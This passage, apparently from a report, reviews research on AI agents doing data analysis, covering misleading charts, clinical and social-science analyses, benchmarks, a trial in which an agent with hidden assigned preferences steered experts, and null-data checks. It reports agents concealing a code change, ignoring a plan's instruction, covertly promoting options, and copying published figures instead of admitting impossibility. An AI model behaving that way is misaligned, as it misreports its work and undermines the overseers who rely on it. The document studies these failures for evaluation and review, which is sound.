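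The models in these experiments were all told to look for faults. *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026) asked agents to rate flawed charts without mentioning that anything might be wrong, and its results suggest that the agents gave too little weight to misleading features. A user who asks an agent whether a chart "looks good" may therefore learn little about the chart's accuracy.

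Agents can also act on what a misleading chart suggests. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 140 tasks in which an agent had to read a chart on a web page and submit a decision, such as which region should receive priority. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether the chart was misleading. All 13 models have since been superseded.

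| | Success with a sound chart | Success with a misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 51% |
| Average of 13 models | 77% | 43% |

In 689 cases, a model answered correctly with the sound chart but not with the misleading one. In 616 of these, it chose the wrong answer that the misleading chart was designed to suggest. A general warning about misleading charts raised the average success rate of six models only from 41% to 46%.

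The researchers chose charts known to be deceptive and did not test people on the same tasks, so the results do not show how often agents go wrong with everyday charts or whether people would do better. In one of the successes, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater as the largest source in a chart, but changed its answer after listing the figures as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater. This suggests that an agent with the original data should base its conclusions on the numbers rather than on the chart's appearance.

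### What a reviewer should compare

The agent might title its chart of the earlier satisfaction scores, 50 and 52, "Customer satisfaction jumped after the redesign". A reviewer can check it in three steps.

The reviewer should recalculate at least one plotted value from the original file, using the same filters and grouping. If the scores cover only customers who replied, the chart should be labelled accordingly. It also helps to check that no group is missing, that the first and last periods are complete, and that every point falls within the axes. In this case, the reviewer would find that the averages are correct but the bars start at 48.

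**The caption should match the chart.** When the axis starts at zero, the bars are almost the same height, so "jumped" is hard to justify. The title also implies that the redesign caused the increase, but the chart shows only that the increase came after the redesign. "Average satisfaction was 50 before the redesign and 52 after it" would be accurate.

The reviewer should check the claimed rise in satisfaction against the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages, rather than judge by whether the two error bars overlap. Suppose each average comes from a separate group of 100 customers, with a standard deviation of 10. The interval runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 4.8, so the data do not establish that satisfaction rose. With a standard deviation of 7, the 95% error bars would still overlap, but the interval would run from a rise of 0.1 points to a rise of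 3.9, which excludes zero.

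## Which stages agents perform reliably and which still need an expert

Most of the studies described so far tested one part of an analysis. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues followed an agent through five stages, from choosing a research question to writing up the results.

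### A clinical analysis in five stages

The data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and covered 7,802 eyes and 118,255 clinic visits between 2008 and 2020. The patients were receiving eye injections for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. An earlier study had analysed these records and released its code, so its published results could be used for comparison. That study measured how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

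The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have superseded. The researchers ran it in Claude's chat mode, in Claude Code and in Cowork, the most autonomous of the three. In nine runs, it proposed research questions from the data alone. In another nine, it wrote a statistical plan from a general aim and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan that the researchers supplied. One of these failed completely, which left 17 finished analyses from the last two sets of runs.

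| Stage | What went well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propose questions | Two graders gave the 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance | Novelty averaged 3.0, and some questions needed variables that the file did not contain |
| Plan the analysis | All nine plans chose suitable statistical methods | Some were vague about which variables to include |
| Select the eyes | With a supplied plan, seven of eight finished runs selected the right number | Without one, seven of nine runs left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes |
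| Fit the models | Estimates of median times were almost identical in all 17 runs | In five runs, the main estimate from the regression was clearly too low |
| Write up the results | Eight summaries were satisfactory and seven had minor problems | Two contained errors that could mislead doctors |

The agent's code left out the 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality where the published analysis did not, like writing "more than" instead of "at least". The agent made this mistake in all six chat and Claude Code runs where it wrote its own plan, so repeating the analysis in either mode would not have exposed it.

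In this case, the missing eyes barely affected the main estimate, a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in different groups. In the published analysis, eyes that started with five more letters reached good vision at 1.43 times the rate. Five of the runs with missing eyes reported a ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵). But eye doctors normally use steps of five letters, so a reader expecting that scale would take 1.075 to mean that starting vision hardly mattered.

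With a detailed plan, the agent selected the eyes correctly but still made other mistakes. The researchers told it in the plan to leave the number of injections out of the regression and explained why, but the agent included it anyway. In four of the eight finished runs with this plan, the hazard ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. Doctors decide whether to give more injections partly by how an eye is responding, so the number of injections may be a result of the patient's progress as well as a cause.

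The agent's two best plans came with some of its worst code. One of these scripts crashed, and the agent reported results from a corrected version without disclosing the change. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but a reviewer who approves an agent's plan still needs to compare it with the code.

### An error that called for a clinician

The most serious error occurred in a Cowork run that used Python instead of R, the language of the published analysis. The program had to split each eye's follow-up into time intervals, one per row. It created 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis, and ran without an error message.

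Concordance, one of the usual measures of quality, even rose from 0.749 in the published analysis to 0.867. It is the proportion of pairs of cases that a model ranks in the right order.

The faulty code also reversed a result. The agent reported that better vision at the start was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision. A clinician would expect the opposite and suspect a bug. An eye that starts at 85 letters can lose 15 and still have good vision, while one that starts at 71 falls below the threshold after losing two. The agent noted that the result was surprising, but explained it instead of investigating it.

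Comparing the report with the program's output would not have caught this mistake, because the output was already wrong. Comparing the row count with the one in the published analysis would have caught it, but a new analysis has no published version to compare with.

Agreement with the published analysis doesn't prove that a result is correct either. Wu and colleagues found that several variables violated an assumption of the published regression, and that its code didn't account for some eyes belonging to the same patient. None of the agent's original runs tested the assumption. When the researchers later asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to do them but needed to be asked.

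The study covered one agent and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Messier data would probably have caused more trouble at the start of the analysis, when agents can misread codes, units and column names.

### Reproducing an analysis and designing one

Agents are more reliable when someone else has already made the interpretive choices. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents received the original data and code and had to reproduce particular results.

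Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the difference came from repairing old code that had missing packages or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code always got the code to run, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. Both now have newer versions. Agents had already improved rapidly, since the best one in 2024 scored only 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a similar test.

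These scores measure how well agents carry out an existing analysis. The researchers ran the original code three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, but they also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents correctly identified all ten as impossible. When the agents also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they tended to copy the published number rather than report that the task was impossible. Anyone who wants an independent check should therefore withhold the published results.

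*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also tested less structured work. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% on 404 questions with known answers. The best agent framework averaged 61.86 out of 100 on 30 open-ended problems from modelling competitions.

Neither score describes today's best agents, because the 61.86 came from DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, and GPT-5.1 is about a year old. The software around the model also made a large difference. On 198 practical questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% with the basic tools and 85% with the CrewAI agent framework. The researchers also made the test harder by rewriting many of the questions that two older models had answered correctly.

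On the open-ended problems, the best framework scored 91 for practicality and 71.5 for the structure of its reports, but only 56.5 for its use of the data and 52.5 for its modelling. A well-organised report is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is sound.

*DSAEval* provides a breakdown of what went wrong across 13 models and 641 data science problems. Two language models judged the agents' work, and their comments on 8,308 imperfect runs mentioned these problems:

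| Problem | Share of imperfect runs |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | 52.1% |
| Charts or interpretation of results | 41.8% |
| Understanding of the data | 39.2% |
| Methodological or statistical reasoning | 35.3% |
| Data preparation | 29.6% |
| Training or validation of predictive models | 19.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a run could have several problems. They are not failure rates, because any run that scored below 10 out of 10 counted as imperfect. Nearly every run did, and a result as good as the reference answer scored just 5 or 6 under the marking guide. Still, the judges found fault with the statistical reasoning in about a third of runs. The best of the 13 models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now well behind the leading models.

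In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found that agents handled files better than analysis. They tested agents on 344 tasks, including 102 from the financial technology company Ant Group. Failures most often involved validating data, summarising them or calculating statistics. The best combination of model and agent software scored 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 31.6% to 46.7% depending on the software it ran in, so a low score may reflect a poor match between model and software.

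### Whether the same request gives the same answer

A good result from one run may be luck. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho sent each of 41 university-level questions to a model 100 times. GPT-4o succeeded and failed almost equally often on some of the medium and hard questions, and the researchers described a single run on these as "close to a coin toss".

Performance also varied between the steps of a single question. When asked to test whether an average equalled 10, the model chose the right test all 100 times. But it got the test statistic, p-value or critical region right only 72% of the time, and explained what the result meant for the problem 76% of the time.

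Another question required principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few components. In 99% of runs, the model identified the need to rescale the variables, but it justified the number of components in only 16%. The second figure may be an unfair measure, because the question did not ask for a justification.

The researchers ran these tests between March and June 2025 and do not claim that the results apply to newer models. Claude Code was much steadier in SocSci-Repro-Bench, where its overall accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 94.5% across three runs.

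### How quickly the gap is closing

Tests of newer models show large improvements. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for eight models on 203 tasks in genetics and related fields. The agents had to judge whether data were sound, carry out analyses that might contain a trap, and propose a hypothesis and defend it against criticism. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three of the models, and the share of perfect scores across all eight.

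| Stage | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Perfect scores, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data | 36 | 85 | 86 | 60.8% |
| Carry out and verify the analysis | 36 | 82 | 77 | 34.2% |
| Propose and defend a hypothesis | 51 | 63 | 73 | 0.6% |

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the best scores in the first two rows more than doubled in about a year and a half. The 0.6% looks worse than it is because a perfect score required a hypothesis that was both novel and well supported.

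In one of the traps, the agent had to find regions of the genome that carried a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting suits marks that cover narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones. With the default, the program runs normally and returns a result that looks complete, but it splits the broad regions into pieces and underestimates the total area they cover. A biologist who knows the mark would change the setting.

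Agents in this study also rejected some sound data, and they sometimes recognised a limitation but left it out of their conclusions.

Scores are much lower when every part of a long analysis has to be right. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's report from August, describes 97 scientific tasks in which the code, data files, charts and written report all had to agree. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 received full credit on only 20.6% of them.

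Agents' most impressive results are on well-defined calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. In October, they reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

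Weaker models still made mistakes that an expert would have noticed. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

All 50 problems specified what to calculate and had an answer that the researchers could check. Chandra and colleagues explain that physicists reach this point only after building a theory, choosing a question and turning it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to an easier problem when the original proves too hard, but the researchers did not measure this.

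Statistics may also be harder for agents than these results suggest, since *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that they can make subtle errors even in well-defined hypothesis tests. AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but a computer can check a proof. Many questions in data analysis are not well defined, and no such check can settle, for example, whether a company should count a paused subscription as a cancellation.

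### What agents and experts contribute at each stage

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections.

| Stage | What an agent can do | How to check the result | What an expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suggest many relevant questions | Search for earlier studies and confirm that the file has the necessary variables | Which answers would affect a decision |
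| Understand the data | Find the relevant files and columns | Compare codes, units and rows with the documentation | How people recorded the data, and what the documentation leaves out |
| Select the cases | Apply explicit rules | Count the cases after each step and inspect those on the boundary | Which people or events the answer should cover |
| Plan the analysis | Choose a standard method and write a detailed plan | Confirm that the plan estimates the intended quantity | Which variables are confounders and which are results of the treatment |
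| Write and run the code | Produce working code and repair most crashes | Compare the model formula and number of rows with the plan | Which default settings do not suit the data |
| Reproduce an existing analysis | Reproduce most results from the original data and code | Withhold the published results until the agent has finished | Whether the original method was sound |
| Build a predictive model | Build and compare many versions | Score the final model on data that played no part in building it | Which information will be available when people use the model |
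| Draw charts | Produce readable charts | Recalculate some of the plotted values and inspect the axes | How large a difference has to be to matter |
| State the conclusion | Summarise the results in clear language | Trace each number to the program's output and compare each claim with the estimate and its uncertainty | Whether the result is plausible, and what else could explain it |

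## Why a human reviewer may not correct the agent

The division of work in the table above depends on experts making the decisions left to them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code, runs the numbers and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the agent they used (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). The experts mostly adopted whichever option the agent favoured, and few mentioned it afterwards.

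### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They spent about an hour analysing synthetic data with Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which newer models have since superseded. They submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation either to offer the service to every farm or to end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board required a productivity gain of about 3–4% before expanding the service.

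Each participant had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences between the farms | Compare how productivity changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
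| Which farms the estimate covers | All members of the cooperative | Only the farms that enrolled |
| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

Experts could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the result. In an invented example, the service raises a farm's harvest by 5% and its costs by 4%. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, which meets the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by about 1% (1.05 ÷ 1.04), which falls short of it. Yield per hectare matters more if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per dollar matters more if it is short of money.

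The participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying any data, and to abandon that option if the data clearly contradicted it.

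Across the four analytical decisions, participants ended up choosing the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if its preference had made no difference. So roughly 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

Many participants may have had no opinion at first. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Disagreement made a switch 53 percentage points more likely, which implies that they switched about 7% of the time when the agent agreed.

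Herdagdelen and colleagues then asked the participants to justify their choices. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened. About half (52%) rated their recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's preferences, and those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

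The 15% figure does not show that participants were hiding the agent's role. They were asked why the method was suitable, and may have repeated an argument they found convincing without saying where they heard it. The trial does not establish whether they were persuaded or simply went along with the agent. In either case, most would have defended the opposite choice if the random assignment had gone the other way.

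### How earlier choices shaped the recommendation

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

This is weak evidence that the agent had no influence at this stage. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or large. The estimate is imprecise partly because each participant made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

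One would also expect a smaller effect, because by then the participants had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. If the estimate was 5%, it was hard for the agent to argue for ending the service. But if the agent had earlier persuaded the participant to measure yield per dollar, the estimate might have been 1%, and ending the service would have seemed the obvious choice. The 17 points do not include this indirect influence, because a separate coin flip set the agent's preference for each decision.

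In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict each participant's recommendation using only the preferences they had assigned to the agent for the four analytical decisions. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so using the assigned preferences led to about ten more correct predictions. The figure is uncertain with so few participants, but it is consistent with the large effect on the analytical decisions.

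The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead participants to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent's preference raised the chance of this by 23 percentage points, but the result is inconclusive (p = 0.110).

Most of the agent's influence came from the choices that produced the estimate, so a manager who checked only whether each recommendation followed from the estimate would have missed that influence.

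### Is it a mistake to follow the agent?

Researchers who study overreliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice from an AI or reject right advice. That approach doesn't work here because neither option was wrong. Accepting a capable adviser's suggestion may also have been reasonable, since the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming.

The agent also seems to have prevented many ordinary mistakes. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses made with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those made without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

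Only 11 people worked without the agent, and the researchers did not assign them to that group at random. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) were flawed, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0005), but the people in the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. The 55% is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 83%. The agent probably reduced errors, since agents are good at writing working code and applying standard methods, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

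An analyst who uses an agent can make fewer errors but also exercise less independent judgement. An agent that fixes the analyst's code may also choose what the code measures, and that choice can be wrong for a particular client even if statisticians in general would accept it. For example, a cooperative that is short of land needs to know its yield per hectare. If the agent picks at random between that and one other measure, the cooperative will get the wrong one half the time.

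Deference also makes analysts less independent of one another. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Suppose several analysts use this agent and each follows it in 86% of decisions, independently from one decision to the next. About 55% would make the same four analytical choices (0.86⁴), compared with about 6% if everyone chose at random. A board that hired three analysts for separate opinions might mostly get the agent's opinion from all of them. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, IT之家 reports.

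The 86% may overstate the influence of an ordinary agent, because this one had instructions to argue for a side and an ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. The trial also used only one task, and almost a third of the participants had at most two years of professional analysis experience. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much participants deferred, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

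The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced which tests they chose. This is unlikely to explain a difference of 72 points, and two of the four effects they registered were not significant. Late registration would be a greater concern if the main result had been close to the significance threshold.

### What reviewers see and what they miss

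The participants in the trial could question the agent as it worked. Someone who reviews a finished report has less information, because the report usually describes only the options the agent chose. A reviewer can confirm that the code does the difference-in-differences analysis correctly, but may never learn that the agent considered another method or that the other method would have reversed the result.

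Human experts approved most of the analyses in Miao and colleagues' experiment, even though agents with opposing beliefs had reached opposing conclusions. Each report was reasonable on its own, and the problem became visible only when somebody compared several of them. Turner similarly says of the Anthropic trial that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

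The agent's explanation can also discourage questions. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A reviewer who reads a fluent argument for weighting farms by production may accept it without considering the argument for counting every farm equally, which might have been just as convincing.

Reviewers also miss real errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent on a task from the company's hiring process for data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The agent was GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have superseded.

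The data did not record who had left, as the written instructions stated, so the participants had to construct a substitute. Without direction, the agent typically made one from the same columns that it then used as predictors. For example, it might label people who attended few meetings as leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict who would leave. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more is not evidence that the model can predict who will really leave.

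Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. The researchers classed eight of the 20 participants as experts, based on self-reported data science experience and confidence. Two experts and no novices recognised that their model was circular. Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, but three experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three subagents without looking at the intermediate steps, then ran out of time to review the result.

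Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their work. Those who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not measurably better. The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. The time limit also made careful review difficult, since job applicants normally had several days for the task, but many people use agents under similar time pressure.

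User satisfaction is no more reliable as a check. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom received advice from AIs with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. In financial decisions, 87% of those who used one of these AIs called it helpful, as did 79% of those who used another that also had persuasion tactics. The participants were making everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, rather than reviewing an analysis.

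AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. This matters in data analysis because sometimes the right conclusion is that the data cannot answer the question, as some of Breznau and colleagues' human teams decided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

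When AI was available, hardly anyone declined to answer. Participants with AI gave correct answers about a third as often as those without it, yet were almost twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The drop in accuracy would not apply to everyday use, where AI advice is often right, but the increase in confidence is worrying because the advice gave them no good reason for it.

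Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first number or suggestion that people encounter pulls their judgement towards it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recounts several examples:

- In a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.
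- When researchers altered the asking prices of houses, estate agents' valuations shifted as much as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.
- Biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's views on topics such as the death penalty while they wrote essays, and a warning beforehand did not help.

Requarth distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's whole view of the problem has shifted. An expert may be better than other people at the first but not at the second. In May 2026, Requarth wrote that nobody had tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifted without their noticing. The Anthropic trial only partly fills this gap, because it lasted about an hour and its participants were new to farming.

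Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before stating a preference, but the trial did not test either idea. KIberblick advises people to write down their own preference before they prompt the agent. This may help those who would otherwise have no view, but it is unlikely to be enough, since participants who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. Hearing the best case for each option seems more promising because it gives the analyst something to compare.

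### Who answers for an error

Suppose the cooperative ends an advisory service that was helping its members, because the agent suggested a measure that did not suit their needs. The agent's developer influenced the agent's choice of measure through training but knew nothing about the cooperative. The analyst knew what the cooperative wanted but did not question the measure, and the board saw only the recommendation.

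*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, a 2026 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, warns that using AI agents can create responsibility gaps. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* explains that if researchers rely heavily on agents and a mistaken, biased or invented result harms someone, it may be unclear who should answer for it. The essay calls for urgent thought about which research tasks to automate at all.

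Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 article based on interviews with 17 scientists, holds that whoever delegates work to an agent remains responsible for it. It adds that anyone who delegates a data analysis needs to understand which methods and files the agent used and whether the results are reproducible.

This rule makes it clear who is to blame, which should encourage people to check the agent's work. But an analyst could meet all of Ai2's conditions and still not know that another defensible method would have reversed the recommendation. Turner's standard is more demanding. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. Several participants in the Anthropic trial could probably have given the first explanation by repeating the agent's arguments,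 but to give the second they would have had to consider the options the agent rejected.

An organisation that requires a signature usually treats it as evidence that somebody exercised independent judgement. According to KIberblick, the researchers conclude that this evidence has become weaker, and that teams should decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them.

Understanding the work may take considerable time. In Ma and colleagues' study, the seven participants who best understood their work had completed 30% of the required content on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. An employer who rewards only finished reports gives analysts a reason to sign work they do not understand. The Hastings essay also warns that researchers may lose their skills and the confidence to challenge an AI. If junior analysts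 never choose measures or comparisons themselves, fewer people will be able to review those choices.

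## Checks that can expose a misleading analysis

Experts tend to adopt whichever option an agent favours, so asking them to read its reports more carefully may not be enough. Other checks depend less on the reviewer's opinion. A user can alter the data and see whether the answer changes, compare the report with the code, or decide how to interpret the results before the agent produces them.

### Running the agent on data with nothing to find

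**Null data** are data with any real relationship removed, so the right answer is known to be "no effect". One way to make them is to shuffle each column of a file separately. In a file of schools, this would pair one school's class size with another school's test scores. Each column keeps its average and spread, but any remaining relationship between columns is due to chance.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, built two checks on this idea in April. They gave an agent 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, and compared its answers on the real data with those on shuffled data. In both cases, they also made one of five changes that should not affect a careful analyst's answer:

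- adding irrelevant columns;
- replacing the column names with labels such as "feature1";
- swapping the column names around, while leaving the data and the descriptions as they were;
- telling the agent that the answer is probably yes;
- telling the agent that the answer is probably no.

The agent was GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have superseded. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). With 20 runs for each change, it answered each question 100 times on real data and 100 times on shuffled data.

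The **Yes check** tests whether the average answer on the real data exceeds 50 by more than variation between runs could explain. A program draws 100 answers at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or lower.

The **Overlap check** tests whether the agent answers differently when there is something to find. It uses the overlap coefficient:

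OVL = ∫ min(*f*_alt(*x*), *f*_null(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f*_alt is a smooth curve showing how common each answer *x* is on the real data, and *f*_null is the same for the shuffled data. The formula takes the lower of the two curves at every answer and measures the area beneath it. An invented example with four ranges of answers shows the idea:

| Answer | Shuffled data | Real data | Smaller of the two |
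|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 26–50 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 51–75 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 76–100 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 40%, so the overlap is 0.40. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are distributed identically. Rewolinski and colleagues count an overlap below 0.2 as a pass.

### Why the mortgage data passed and the school data failed

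Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows six of them.

| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking lecturers get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
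| Do Californian schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |

More of the answers about schools than about mortgages fell in the same range as the answers on shuffled data, though the two questions look similar on real data alone. Both averages on real data are slightly above 50, and the schools' average is higher. The answers about schools also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 19.9 compared with 16.4 for mortgages.

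Rewolinski and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that a positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data. For the schools, a different explanation seems more likely. The agent usually gave a firm no on the shuffled school data, so most of the overlap probably comes from runs on the real data in which it also answered no. That would mean the agent could recognise noise but did not answer the real question consistently from run to run.

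Whether a dataset passes also depends on the limit chosen. The mortgage data would have failed with a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the school data would have passed with a limit of 0.3.

Passing shows only that the agent found some relationship, which may be too weak to justify a decision. The researchers therefore tried a stricter comparison, replacing the shuffled data with data in which the relationship explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The mortgage and football data no longer passed, because the agent also tended to answer yes when the relationship was that weak. A school deciding whether smaller classes justify the cost of more teachers would need a comparison like this, and someone at the school would have to choose the minimum effect.

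### How much a single run can mislead

For each of the 11 questions, the agent answered yes in at least one run on the real data, although six of the datasets failed at least one check. A user who ran the agent once could therefore have received a yes to any of the questions.

The agent also sometimes answered yes on shuffled data. In one run, it tested whether age, sex and help from others affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. It found that males cracked nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012), while age and help made no significant difference, and it gave a "weak yes" of 60. Since the researchers had shuffled the data, the difference between the sexes was due to chance.

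To find where runs diverge, Rewolinski and colleagues used a different agent framework and had a language model compare the runs step by step. The runs agreed most on which variable to study, which is often clear from the question. They agreed less on what to adjust for and which model to fit, and least on the conclusion. The harmless changes made the answers more variable but did not shift them in a consistent direction.

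People's conclusions vary too. Three data scientists scored the reports of the 29 human teams in the red-card study on the same 0–100 scale, and 76% of the reports scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

Two hundred runs per question would cost about $340 at the price of Miao and colleagues' analyses, but most questions need fewer. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs gave the same result as the full set of 100 more than 95% of the time. The school data needed more than 50 runs, and the mortgage result did not settle until about 100. Even 100 may be too few for the mortgage data, because the researchers compared each smaller sample with the full set, so agreement at 100 was guaranteed. Two or three runs can mislead, because the Yes check will give a tiny p-value if all of them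 happen to be above 50.

Most importantly, a stable answer can still be biased. Shuffling removes confounded associations along with real effects, so an agent that mistakes a confounded association for an effect will answer yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data, and pass both checks. The mortgage result shows that the agent leaned towards yes on average, not that gender caused any bank's decision. An agent that misreads a column the same way every time can also pass.

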